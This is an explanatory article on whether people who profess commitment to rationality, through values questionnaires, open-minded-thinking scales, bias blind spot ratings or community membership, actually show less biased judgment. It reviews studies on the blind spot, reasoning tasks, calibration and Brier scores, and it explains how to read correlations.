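# Does Professing Commitment to Rationality Predict Less Biased Judgment?

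## What counts as professing rationality, and how is biased judgment measured?

Professed commitment to rationality is what people say about their values in forming beliefs, their thinking habits, or their freedom from bias. Since the 1990s, psychologists have compared these statements with performance on tasks that reveal biased judgment, meaning consistent error in one direction. The comparison matters when someone has to choose people for their judgment and has little to go on except what those people say about themselves.

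Suppose two people apply to a foundation for a job judging which of its projects are likely to work. Ruth tells the interviewers that she looks for reasons she might be wrong, that she dropped a favourite theory last year when the data went against it, and that people should follow the evidence wherever it leads. Martin says little about how he reasons, but he brings 200 dated predictions about similar projects, each with a probability, and a score that a colleague calculated once the results were in. Ruth may well be the better judge, but she might have given the same answers if she were a poor one, whereas poor predictions would have given Martin a worse score. How much weight Ruth's answers deserve depends on how strongly such answers correlate with performance across many people.

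### Five kinds of professed commitment

Ruth's remarks combine several claims that researchers treat separately. In *Moralized Rationality*, Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka (2016) used one questionnaire to measure how much people value rationality and another to measure how far they see it as a moral duty. The six statements on valuing rationality all concern the respondent's own priorities, for example "It is important to me personally to be a rational person." The nine on moral duty include "It is immoral to hold irrational beliefs." For two of those nine, disagreeing raises the score, which helps identify people who agree with everything.

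Someone can care about being rational without thinking less of people who don't. But a moral duty applies to everyone, and Ståhl and colleagues expected people who see rationality as a duty to condemn those who reason badly. A high score on moral duty therefore partly reflects a person's view of how others reason, and someone can score high while rarely examining their own reasoning.

Reports of open-minded habits usually come from questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking (AOT), the willingness to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, an entry in an inventory of such measures by UBC Sauder, a Canadian business school, includes the item "People should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong." The item is about people in general, so agreement may reflect a habit, an aspiration, or just an opinion about good manners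 in argument. UBC Sauder warns that the questionnaire is "not a measure of thinking itself."

A person can also profess rationality by claiming to be less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, measured it with 14 short descriptions of biases, avoiding loaded words such as "bias" and "error" where possible. One describes the halo effect, the tendency to think an attractive person nicer or more able than the facts warrant. Respondents rate from 1 to 7 how much they show each tendency, and then how much the average American does. If Ruth gives the average American a 6 and herself a 3, she scores the difference, 3, on that item, and her blind spot score is the average over all 14. Despite the name, a high score does not prove that she is wrong about herself. Some people are less biased than average,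 and she would have to be tested for the biases to find out whether she is one of them.

Finally, some people profess rationality by joining a group that values it. The best-known example is the rationality community, a loose network around websites such as LessWrong whose members study biases and try to reason better. There is no standard questionnaire item for membership, but a survey can ask whether someone belongs, how often they attend meetings or how much of the group's writing they have read. Because membership takes time, it is a stronger sign of commitment than ticking a box on a questionnaire. It is also harder to interpret, since people also join for friends and work, and members may differ from everyone else in education and ability before they join.

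A person can show one of these five kinds of professed commitment without showing the others. Someone who cares a great deal about rationality may, for that very reason, rate herself as biased as anybody else. She would then look committed on the valuing questionnaire but make no claim to be less biased than others on the blind spot one. A finding about one kind therefore doesn't carry over to the others without separate evidence.

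### What the tests measure

Measures of biased judgment vary just as much. One kind is the heuristics-and-biases task, in which an appealing intuitive answer conflicts with the answer that logic or probability supports. In the Linda problem, participants read about a woman who cares deeply about discrimination and social justice and has joined anti-nuclear demonstrations, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The description fits a feminist bank teller better, but every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so she cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

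Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, accept that the Linda problem is a trick question and defend that design. On an intelligence test, people can tell what kind of answer an item calls for, and there is no tempting wrong answer. In the Linda problem, they have to notice for themselves that a rule of probability applies, so it separates those who only know the rule from those who also use it unprompted.

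Frederick's *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* gives a shorter example. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Finding it takes a little arithmetic as well as checking one's first answer, and a wrong answer may come from weakness in either.

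Some tasks test whether people can judge an argument's logic separately from whether they believe its conclusion. Stanovich and Toplak give this example: all living things need water; roses need water; therefore, roses are living things. The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid. The same reasoning would prove that steam engines are alive, since they also need water. People who accept the argument about roses because they know roses are alive show belief bias, which means that their knowledge of the world has interfered with their judgment of the logic.

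Myside bias is searching for, judging or producing evidence in a way that favours a view one already holds and cares about. To measure it, a researcher might ask students whether they should pay the full cost of their university education, then have them write down every argument they can think of on both sides. A student who opposes the idea and writes six arguments against it and two in favour has a myside score of four. In another version, participants grade other people's arguments, and the researcher checks whether they give arguments for their own side higher marks than equally good arguments for the other side.

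Myside tasks differ from syllogisms in two ways that affect what a score means. Instructions for syllogisms usually tell people to set aside what they know and treat the premises as true, while myside tasks often include no such instruction. Myside tasks also lack an agreed right answer. A person with good grounds for a view will know more arguments for it and has some reason to doubt a report that contradicts it, so a one-sided list of arguments is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than a wrong answer to the Linda problem. Stanovich and Toplak concede that it is hard to show that myside thinking is irrational in any given case.

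Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches the share of their answers that are right. In a simple test, people answer a long quiz and say how sure they are of each answer. The researcher then groups all the answers that a person marked as 80% certain. If 40 of 50 such answers are right, the person is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 are right, their accuracy is 60%, and they are overconfident by 20 percentage points.

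Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. These forecasts lack what van Gelder (2015), in *Brier score composition*, calls resolution, which means giving different forecasts when the actual chances differ.

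The Brier score rewards both qualities at once. It goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, and it is the usual yardstick in forecasting tournaments, including those that produced the "superforecasters", an elite group whom the organisers picked for top accuracy. For a yes-or-no question the calculation is

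Brier score = (f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Say Martin gave one project an 80% chance of meeting its target. If it did, his score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it failed, his score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident forecast of the wrong outcome scores 1, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. Brier's own version adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, which doubles the figure on a yes-or-no question, so it is worth checking which version someone is quoting.

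One forecast is very little evidence of someone's accuracy, because events with an 80% chance fail to happen a fifth of the time, so scores are averaged over many forecasts. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the example of a 92% forecast for something that happened and a 34% forecast for something that did not, which score 0.0064 and 0.1156, for an average of 0.061. Averages are only comparable between people who faced the same questions or equally hard ones. Martin's 200 predictions would look very good if he had picked projects whose success was never in doubt.

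### How to read a correlation

Most of the research relies on the correlation, written r, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. To calculate it, researchers express each person's two scores as distances above or below the group average, in units of the typical spread, then multiply each person's two distances and average the products. People who are high on both measures or low on both raise r, while people who are high on one and low on the other lower it. If the two measures have no linear relationship, the products cancel out and r is zero.

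Many of the outcomes measure error, so lower scores on them are better. If professed commitment goes with better judgment, it should correlate positively with the number of problems solved but negatively with myside scores and Brier scores.

The size is harder to picture. A common convention calls 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large, but Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, point out that such labels mean little to people outside statistics. A more concrete translation comes from Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*. Pick two people at random. What is the chance that the one who scores higher on the questionnaire also performs better on the test? When both measures follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and do so jointly, the answer is

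chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. The reasoning runs through the gap between the two people on each measure. When r is zero, the two gaps point the same way half the time, as with two coin tosses. As r rises, more and more of the possible pairs have gaps that agree, and the second term is the extra share. At r = 0.5 the arcsine is π/6, which adds one sixth to one half and gives two thirds. East Carolina University's *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* tabulates the chance for a range of values:

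| Correlation (r) | Chance that the higher scorer also performs better |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

For a sense of scale, the heights of fathers and sons correlate at 0.40 in data that the statistician Karl Pearson published in 1896. At that correlation, if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son. At 0.2, an employer who picks the applicant with the better questionnaire score gets the better performer 56 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. That is close to guessing when the choice is between Ruth and one rival, but it could still help an employer who fills thousands of posts.

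A correlation also doesn't show why two measures go together. People with high cognitive ability, meaning they do well on reasoning tests that have right answers, may be better both at solving problems and at recognising which questionnaire answers sound thoughtful. Researchers therefore often check whether a questionnaire still predicts performance among people of similar ability. A questionnaire also does little to distinguish applicants if they all profess devotion to evidence, because their scores barely differ.

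### Three ways self-report can fail

Ruth knows what her interviewers want to hear. Wanting to look good is the most familiar problem with self-report, and psychologists have questionnaires to detect it. Ståhl and colleagues used one with statements such as "When I hear people talking privately, I avoid listening." Few people can honestly call that completely true of themselves, so someone who claims many such virtues is probably exaggerating. Most research participants answer anonymously and gain nothing by impressing anyone, but job applicants do, so a questionnaire that works in an anonymous survey may work less well in hiring.

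Poor self-knowledge can make a sincere answer wrong, and promising anonymity would not correct it. Scopelliti and colleagues explain that people look for bias in themselves by introspection, but the processes behind biased judgment are mostly unconscious. For example, a man who finds a colleague attractive and also thinks she speaks well may remember no moment when her looks swayed him, and conclude that they did not. He can't read other people's thoughts, so he judges them by what they do, which makes their bias easy to see.

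People can also endorse a standard without applying it. Stanovich and Toplak cite the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who first described AOT, as arguing that someone may agree with its principles and follow them in most areas of life, yet still have gaps where they are strongly committed to a view. Questionnaires can easily miss these gaps because their wording is general. A respondent asked whether people should revise their beliefs in response to evidence can truthfully say yes while thinking about which supermarket has the better deli counter, but might answer differently about their vote in the last presidential election. Stanovich and Toplak argue that to learn how people treat evidence on a contested issue, researchers have to present evidence against a belief the person actually holds on that issue and observe how they respond.

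## Can people tell how biased they are?

People mostly can't tell how biased they are, at least when they compare themselves with others. The evidence comes from research on the bias blind spot, the gap between how biased people rate others and how biased they rate themselves. If nearly everyone in a class claims to be less biased than the typical classmate, many of them must be wrong, because the members of a group can't, on average, be less biased than the group's average member. The ratings don't identify which of them are wrong.

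### The first studies and their replication

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students' mean rating was 5.31 for their own susceptibility and 6.75 for the average American's.

Stanford students may reason better than the average American, so the next year the researchers asked 30 students on the same course to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank from 1.44 points to 0.80, and it was statistically reliable for only four of the eight biases individually. But a real difference in reasoning was no longer an obvious explanation for it.

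The second survey also asked about three weaknesses that people easily notice in themselves: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a job will take). The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Pronin and colleagues concluded that vanity could not be the whole explanation, since a vain person would deny procrastinating too. They argued that people admit to the failings they notice, and that most biases are hard to notice in oneself.

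A third survey, of 76 travellers waiting at San Francisco airport, had a similar result. The travellers claimed to be less prone than their fellow passengers only to biases that six independent raters had judged hard to notice in oneself. But the raters also tended to find those biases the most embarrassing, so the survey could not show whether the travellers denied them because they couldn't see them or because they didn't want to have them.

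All of these samples were small. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated the classmate survey with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. The researchers preregistered the study, which means they recorded their plans before collecting the data so that they could not quietly change them to suit the results. The gap appeared in all three samples, at 0.75 points among 45 Hong Kong students and at 1.15 and 1.80 points in two larger groups of American online workers. When the samples were pooled, the gap was 1.00 times the typical spread between people (a measure called d), slightly larger than the original 0.86.

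One of the original findings did not hold up in the two larger samples, where people also claimed to procrastinate less and plan better than others, though this gap was only about a third as large as the one for biases. Chandrashekar and colleagues think the original survey was too small to detect it. Being able to see a weakness in oneself therefore seems to reduce the gap but not eliminate it.

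### Denying a bias just after showing it

People might be more candid about bias in a particular judgment they have just made than about their bias in general. Pronin and colleagues tested this with 91 Stanford students, who compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, including dependability, selfishness and objectivity. Of the 91, 79 rated themselves better than average overall.

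The students then read that 70 to 80% of people overrate themselves in this way. The researchers asked them how the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 said the measures would rate them worse than they had rated themselves. Most of the others stood by their ratings, and about one in eight thought they had been too modest. If half of the 91 students were truly above average, at least 33 of the 79 had overrated themselves, so some of those who stood by their ratings were wrong.

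In the replication's largest sample, 82% of 621 people likewise did not admit any bias. That figure is easy to overinterpret because it includes people who had not rated themselves above average and so had nothing to admit.

In another experiment, people judged the same bias in themselves and in someone else. Twenty pairs of students took a test of "social intelligence" and received made-up scores, one high and one low in each pair. In 15 of the pairs, the student with the high score considered the test more valid than their partner did. The researchers then described this self-serving tendency to the students and asked how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. On a scale from 1 to 7, students in these 15 pairs rated the influence at 4.30 on average for their partner and 3.57 for themselves.

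Nearly all of that difference came from the students with high scores. They thought disappointment had influenced their partner's view (5.00) far more than success had influenced their own (3.67). Students with low scores saw almost as much bias in themselves as in their partner. When the researchers asked how far each opinion reflected a "self-protective" tendency, the difference was too small to rule out chance. This evidence is much weaker than that from the surveys, but it concerns a real judgment that the participants had made minutes earlier.

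### Why looking inward might not help

The best-known explanation is the introspection account, which Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested in 2007. On this account, people judge others by their behaviour but search their own thoughts for signs of bias. They find none and conclude that they were fair, like the man who could not recall being swayed by his colleague's looks.

Pronin (2007) adds a second source of the blind spot, people's conviction that they see the world as it is. When others disagree, people with this conviction need an explanation, and bias is a convenient one. The high-scoring students in the paired experiment may have attributed their partners' complaints to bias because they thought the test was fair.

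If the introspection account is right, sincerely wanting to be objective does little to protect people from bias. A person who cares about objectivity may examine her motives more carefully than most, find no sign of bias, and become more confident that she is objective.

Pronin and Kugler asked Harvard students how they had arrived at their ratings. When judging themselves, the students reported relying more on getting "inside my head" than on how people generally behave. When judging other students, they reported the reverse. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) put the same two questions to 404 adults, who said they relied more on how people generally behave in both cases, though the preference was somewhat weaker when they judged themselves. Participants who relied more on introspection for themselves than for others tended to have larger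 blind spots, but the correlation was only 0.11 and was no longer reliable after controlling for ability and open-mindedness.

So the account does little to explain why some people have larger blind spots than others. But it is unclear how much weight to give either result, because both studies relied on people's reports of how they had reached a judgment, and the account gives reasons to distrust such reports.

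Pride also contributes to the bias blind spot. In *Motivated bias blind spot*, Cruz and Mata (2025) described the same bias to people in terms of either its good or its bad consequences. People who read the favourable description showed a smaller blind spot. This helps settle what the airport survey could not, because the study changed only how appealing the bias sounded.

### Are able and open-minded people more realistic about themselves?

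West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that university students who reasoned better, or who valued open-mindedness more, tended to have larger blind spots. They asked students to rate themselves and others on classic thinking biases, and then tested the students for those biases. They also measured what they called cognitive sophistication in four ways: scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam; short problems like the one about the bat and ball; a questionnaire on enjoying hard thinking; and a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking (AOT). All four measures correlated weakly with larger blind spots, from about 0.10 to 0.26.

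Popular accounts misread this as showing that clever people are more biased. A person has a large blind spot if they claim to be much less biased than other people, whether or not they make more errors. When West and colleagues looked at the errors themselves, ability made little difference. Students with higher SAT scores did slightly better on three of the nine test questions, and there was no reliable difference on the other six. The researchers had also deliberately picked biases that earlier work had found to be unrelated to ability, and able people show less of many other biases.

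West and colleagues suggested that able students had larger blind spots because they knew they usually did better than others on mental tasks and expected to do better on these too. That expectation was reasonable but wrong for the biases in question.

Students' bias on the tests was generally unrelated to how they had compared themselves with others, so those without a blind spot did no better. If Ruth tells her interviewers that she is as biased as other people, that gives them no reason to expect fewer errors from her than from a rival who claims to be objective.

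These results were uncertain, partly because the students reported their own SAT scores, which people can misremember or inflate. Scopelliti and colleagues, whose 14-item scale covers mostly social biases, had also found no link between the blind spot and verbal SAT scores, and a slightly smaller blind spot among people with higher maths scores. Mandel and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with adults in Canada and the United States, testing their cognitive ability directly and giving them an eight-statement AOT questionnaire. The first had 653 participants and used Scopelliti's items. The second, with the 404 people already mentioned, covered six biases and tested people for each.

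The blind spot appeared for every bias in both experiments. It was smaller than in the replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues, at around 0.4 in units of the typical spread. Its correlations with ability and open-mindedness were much as West and colleagues had found:

| Correlation with | Experiment 1 (653 people) | Experiment 2 (404 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **AOT score** | | |
| Blind spot | 0.16 | 0.19 |
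| Rating of own bias | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Rating of others' bias | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| **Cognitive ability** | | |
| Blind spot | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rating of own bias | −0.17 | 0.01 |
| Rating of others' bias | −0.02 | 0.20 |

With correlations of 0.16 and 0.19, if two participants were picked at random, the one who professed more open-mindedness would have the larger blind spot about 55 or 56 times out of 100.

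The separate ratings are more surprising because they changed between experiments. In the first, open-minded people rated everyone, especially themselves, as less biased than other participants did. In the second, they rated their own bias about the same as other participants rated theirs, but rated the average respondent as more biased. Similar blind spot scores therefore reflected different opinions. Mandel and colleagues don't know why the pattern changed. They recommend that researchers report both ratings as well as the gap between them, and they suspect that combining the ratings explains some of the earlier disagreement.

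### Self-assessment against measured bias

The second experiment also directly tested whether people who claim to be less biased than others actually are. Each task had two versions designed to bring out a bias. In the anchoring task, which tests whether a number mentioned beforehand pulls people's estimates towards it, the average answer was about 190 in one version and 845 in the other. Each participant saw only one version of each task, so the researchers could not give individuals a bias score. Instead, they could check whether the difference between versions was smaller among people with high ability, high AOT scores or a large blind spot for that bias.

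| Task | Higher ability | Higher AOT score | Larger blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | less bias | no clear link | no clear link |
| Outcome bias (judging a decision by its result) | less bias | less bias | no clear link |
| Belief bias | less bias | no clear link | no clear link |
| Conjunction (as in the Linda problem) | no clear link | no clear link | no clear link |
| Halo effect | no clear link | no clear link | less bias |
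| Self-serving bias | no clear link | no clear link | no clear link |

People who said they were less biased than others did show less bias on one task, which measured the halo effect. That result could easily be due to chance, because six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive. The single result in favour of AOT could also be due to chance, although AOT has more research behind it, which the next section covers.

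Ability was a better predictor, and was linked to less bias on three of the six tasks. Mandel and colleagues checked whether people with higher ability have larger blind spots because they have noticed that they are less biased. They found no evidence of this on those three tasks.

One question per bias is a crude test that could have missed a modest amount of self-knowledge. But the same tests detected a link with ability three times. If people had a good idea of how prone they were to these biases, it would probably have shown on more than one task.

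### Does the question create the gap?

Mandel and colleagues favour an explanation of the blind spot in which self-deception may play a much smaller part. Researchers typically begin by telling participants that psychologists have found a certain tendency in people, then ask how much the average respondent shows it. Someone who answers "quite a lot" is only repeating what the experts have just told her. The description implies much less about her in particular, so when she rates herself she can draw on what she knows about herself. On this view, the gap between the two ratings comes partly from a sensible reading of the description.

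If so, ratings of others should cluster together, mostly above the midpoint of the scale. Both experiments showed this. In the first, 74% of participants gave others an average rating above the midpoint, while only 50% did so for themselves. In the second, the figures were 78% and 62%. Self-ratings also varied more than ratings of others for every bias.

This is weaker support than it seems. People differ, so even perfectly accurate self-ratings should vary more than everyone's ratings of the same average respondent. The finding that people give others more high ratings than they give themselves is nearly the same as the blind spot itself, so it is little evidence of what causes the blind spot.

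A better test would change the wording and see whether the gap changes too. Pronin and colleagues nearly did this in 2002. After their first survey, they replaced "people" with "some people" in the descriptions to remove any pressure to rate others as biased. The gap shrank but did not disappear. However, they also switched the comparison from the average American to classmates, so either change could have made the gap smaller.

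In Mandel's first experiment, seven of the 14 descriptions attribute the tendency to "some people", including those of the halo effect and the bandwagon effect. Others, such as those of confirmation bias and the ostrich effect, attribute it to people in general. The gaps average about a third of the typical spread in both groups. If participants were mainly repeating what they had read, the gaps should be clearly larger in the second group. This comparison isn't decisive, because the biases differ as well as the wording, but it does not support the objection.

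A detail of the first Stanford survey gives Mandel and colleagues stronger support. The students also rated one of their parents, and saw that parent as no more biased than themselves. The gap seemed to disappear when they thought about a particular person they knew well, as we would expect if the gap comes from being told about people in general.

More recent evidence suggests a different reason for that result. In *Everyone I Don't Like Is Biased*, Walker and colleagues (2026) had participants compare themselves with people they knew personally. Participants claimed to be considerably less biased than someone they disliked, but not less biased than someone they liked. Both were specific people, so the difference cannot come from comparing oneself with people in general. In two further experiments, Democrats and Republicans rated themselves as somewhat less biased than members of their own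 party and much less biased than their opponents. The Stanford result may therefore reflect only that students generally like their parents.

The wording of the question may still inflate the gap somewhat, and nobody has measured by how much. If it does, fewer people are deceiving themselves, and a blind spot score depends partly on how a person reads the question. This hardly matters to someone choosing between applicants, because either way the score doesn't predict how biased an applicant will be.

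### People whose job is to be objective

Most of these participants were students or paid survey-takers with no stake in their answers. Forensic examiners, by contrast, have to be impartial, because courts rely on them to say whether a fingerprint or a DNA sample matches a suspect. Kukucka, Kassin, Zapf and Dror surveyed examiners around the world in 2017, and a 2018 survey by Zappala and colleagues covered forensic evaluators. Mandel and colleagues summarise the two surveys as showing that forensic experts saw bias as a problem in other experts but found much less of it in their own judgments.

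Chandrashekar and colleagues cite work by Dana and Loewenstein (2003) in which doctors considered themselves immune to the influence of gifts from drug companies but thought their peers were strongly affected. *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* (Pronin and Hazel, 2023) reports the same asymmetry in investing, human resources and law.

Surveys like these record opinions, not the quality of casework, so some of the examiners who trusted their own judgment may have been right to do so. But they can't all have been less biased than their colleagues, and training and a professional duty of impartiality had evidently not taught them to recognize bias in themselves as readily as in one another. An examiner who thinks bias is other people's problem also has little reason to want safeguards on his own work, such as not being told which suspect the police favour.

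## Do people who endorse rational standards make fewer reasoning errors?

People who endorse rational standards tend to make fewer reasoning errors, unlike people who merely claim to be less biased than others, but this depends on the standard. Those who agree that people should take account of evidence against their own views do somewhat better on many reasoning tasks. Saying that it is important to be rational predicts very little by itself.

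### Caring about rationality

Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka's Importance of Rationality Scale measures how much people prioritize being rational themselves, while their Moralized Rationality Scale measures how much people see rationality as a duty for everyone. Ståhl and van Prooijen (2017), in *Epistemic Rationality*, reported correlations of 0.22 to 0.43 between the two scales, so many people score high on one but not the other.

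Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka found that people who scored high on the moral scale were harsher in judging people who formed beliefs irrationally, wanted more distance from them and were keener to see them punished. Caring about one's own rationality predicted these reactions less well.

Ståhl and van Prooijen surveyed 343 Americans online to see whether either attitude goes with better-founded beliefs. Participants filled in both scales and solved seven short problems like the one about the bat and ball. They then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed in six paranormal phenomena, such as astrology and reincarnation, and in nine conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing. Five more statements measured a general tendency to see conspiracies.

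People who solved more problems believed less in the paranormal, but mainly if they cared about rationality. Among those who cared a lot (one standard deviation, or typical spread, above the average), each extra standard deviation in problem solving went with a paranormal rating 0.72 points lower. Among those who cared little, the difference was 0.16 points, which could be due to chance. For belief in conspiracy theories, the differences were 0.57 and 0.11 points.

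Ståhl and van Prooijen conclude that skepticism requires both cognitive ability and the motivation to use it. A clever person who doesn't much care whether her beliefs are true can fail to use her ability, or use it to think up arguments for what she would like to believe.

The wish alone was only very weakly related to belief. The table shows how each attitude related to belief in this study and in a second study of 322 people, controlling for the other attitude and for problem solving.

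| Outcome | Caring about one's own rationality | Seeing rationality as a moral duty |
|---|---|---|
| Paranormal belief, study 1 | no clear link | no clear link |
| Specific conspiracy theories, study 1 | no clear link | more belief |
| Seeing conspiracies in general, study 1 | more belief | no clear link |
| Paranormal belief, study 2 | no clear link | less belief |
| Specific conspiracy theories, study 2 | no clear link | no clear link |

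People who cared more about being rational were more inclined to see conspiracies in general. This pattern came mostly from participants who cared a lot about being rational but did badly on the problems. Ståhl and van Prooijen suggest that these participants may have been looking for the truth without the skills to find it.

The second study replicated the main result for paranormal belief but not for conspiracy theories, where the pattern was in the same direction but weak enough to be due to chance. It also included three questions about numbers and a ten-word vocabulary test, to separate general cognitive ability from the habit of checking one's first answer. Among people who cared about rationality, those with more cognitive ability believed less in the paranormal. After the researchers accounted for this, scores on the bat-and-ball problems did not explain any more of the pattern.

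So when Ruth says she cares about evidence, her interviewers learn something only if they also know that she reasons well. Even then, this pattern has held up twice for only one outcome, belief in the paranormal.

### From a theory of good thinking to 13 statements

Questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) cover something more specific. Baron coined the term in the 1980s as part of a theory of how people ought to think. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) summarizes AOT as involving weighing contrary evidence, spending enough time on a problem before giving up, and considering other people's opinions carefully.

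Keith Stanovich and Richard West produced the first widely used questionnaire in 1997. They wrote some of the statements themselves, including "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" (disagreeing with it raises the score). They took others from existing questionnaires on dogmatism, black-and-white thinking and openness as a personality trait. Their group added nine statements on revising beliefs in 1999, and by 2007 the questionnaire had grown to 41 statements.

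That version measured a mixture of things, as Stanovich and Toplak acknowledge. One statement borrowed for the 1997 version was "we should look to our religious authorities for decisions on moral issues". Agreeing lowered a person's score, but there was no matching statement about secular authorities, such as a university's expert on medical ethics. Religious people could therefore score lower without deferring to authority any more than others. When Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman analysed the 41 statements in 2018, they found four clusters. Only the cluster about revising beliefs correlated much with superstition or trust in alternative medicine.

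Stanovich, West and Toplak dropped most of the borrowed material from a 30-item version in 2016, and in 2023 Stanovich and Toplak recommended a 13-item version. People answer on a six-point scale with no neutral option. The revisions make results hard to compare across years, because two studies that both report a correlation with "AOT" may have used questionnaires with few statements in common.

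### Errors on reasoning tasks

Much of the evidence on actual errors comes from the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a set of 20 subtests that Stanovich, West and Toplak published in 2016. They cover skills such as reasoning about probability and avoiding overconfidence. Scores on the 30-item AOT questionnaire correlated with performance on all 20 subtests, and helped to predict performance on 17 of them even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. Other laboratories have found links between AOT scores and performance on many individual tasks, including problems like Linda's and tests of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads.

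The count of 17 out of 20 looks much better than the one task out of six in the experiment by Mandel and colleagues, perhaps because their cruder tests missed weak links. But the count doesn't show how strong the links are, because it treats a tiny contribution the same as a large one.

Stanovich and Toplak think cognitive decoupling explains why people who agree with statements about open-mindedness are more likely to answer questions about coin tosses correctly. Decoupling means keeping what one believes apart from a possibility one is working through. The Linda problem requires it twice, first to resist the answer that the description suggests, and then to picture bank tellers and feminist bank tellers and see that the first group contains the second. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that he knew the right answer, yet a voice in his head kept shouting that Linda couldn't just be a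 bank teller.

On this view, people who reject the statement "Coming to decisions quickly is a sign of wisdom" are more willing to keep working on a problem despite a strong intuition about the answer. Stanovich and Toplak call this a conjecture, and the correlations don't test it directly.

These tasks also ask about things people have no emotional stake in, such as whether Linda is a bank teller. When people do care about the answer, higher AOT scores have generally not predicted less myside bias, which is the subject of the next section.

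### Looking for longer

Haran and colleagues found that people with high AOT scores were more accurate because they gathered more information.

In the first of three studies, 183 American adults looked at screens of scattered objects, such as 47 balls in four colours. Each screen appeared for four seconds, and participants could look again as often as they liked before answering. They said which type of object was most common and how sure they were, and gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the total number of objects. The ranges contained the true number only 52% of the time.

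Participants also filled in questionnaires on AOT and three other traits:

- need for cognition, the enjoyment of hard thinking
- grit, or perseverance towards long-term goals
- maximizing, the habit of holding out for the best option instead of settling for a good one

Only actively open-minded thinking (AOT) predicted accuracy, though any of the four traits might keep someone looking. People with higher AOT scores looked more often, picked the most common object more often (a correlation of about 0.18) and gave ranges that more often contained the true number (about 0.28). The extra looks accounted for all of the link between AOT and picking the most common object, and part of the link between AOT and giving accurate ranges.

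In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 220 people to see each screen two, five or eight times instead of letting them choose. Those who saw it five times picked the most common object 72% of the time, compared with 61% for those who saw it twice. Seeing it eight times brought no further gain, perhaps because people were tired. AOT no longer predicted accuracy on either question.

This suggests that high scorers in the first study looked for longer but were no better at using what they saw. They may still weigh evidence better than others in other situations. As Haran and colleagues point out, nobody started with an opinion about the balls that new evidence could contradict.

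In the third study, 200 people predicted the winners of ten American football games from an unnamed past season. Before each prediction they could click to see up to ten facts, such as a team's record or its injuries, and the most accurate participants won small prizes. AOT was again the only one of the four traits that predicted how many facts people viewed.

In six of the games, the team with the better record won. On these, people with higher AOT scores made more correct predictions (a correlation of about 0.21) and were less overconfident. In the other four, the team with the worse record won, so the facts were misleading. On these, people who had gathered more facts did worse, and people with higher AOT scores did no better and possibly slightly worse.

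A forecaster can't know in advance which games will be upsets, so accuracy over all ten games is what matters in practice. Looking only at the six games that went as expected makes AOT seem more useful than it was. Teams with better records usually win, so gathering facts should improve accuracy in the long run, but by less than it did in those six games.

If the foundation gives Ruth and Martin the same file on each project, their AOT scores may do little to predict who will judge it better. The scores should be more predictive if each of them has to decide how much information to seek. The foundation could also set a practice task and count how many documents each applicant requests. In the first study, the number of looks correlated at 0.42 with picking the right object, more than twice as strongly as the questionnaire did.

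### Beliefs are not the same as errors

Many of the largest correlations in this research are with people's beliefs rather than their task performance. Stanovich and Toplak list correlations between AOT and superstition of −0.38 to −0.59 for full questionnaires. At −0.59, the person with the higher AOT score in a random pair would be the less superstitious one about 70% of the time. For belief in conspiracy theories, the correlations range from −0.07 to −0.48, which correspond to 52% and 66% on the same pairwise comparison.

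The highest figure in each range comes from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small online jobs. University samples in the same research gave lower figures. Students probably vary less in education and ability than online workers do, and correlations shrink when people vary less. The figure of −0.07 comes from a study that used the old 41-item questionnaire.

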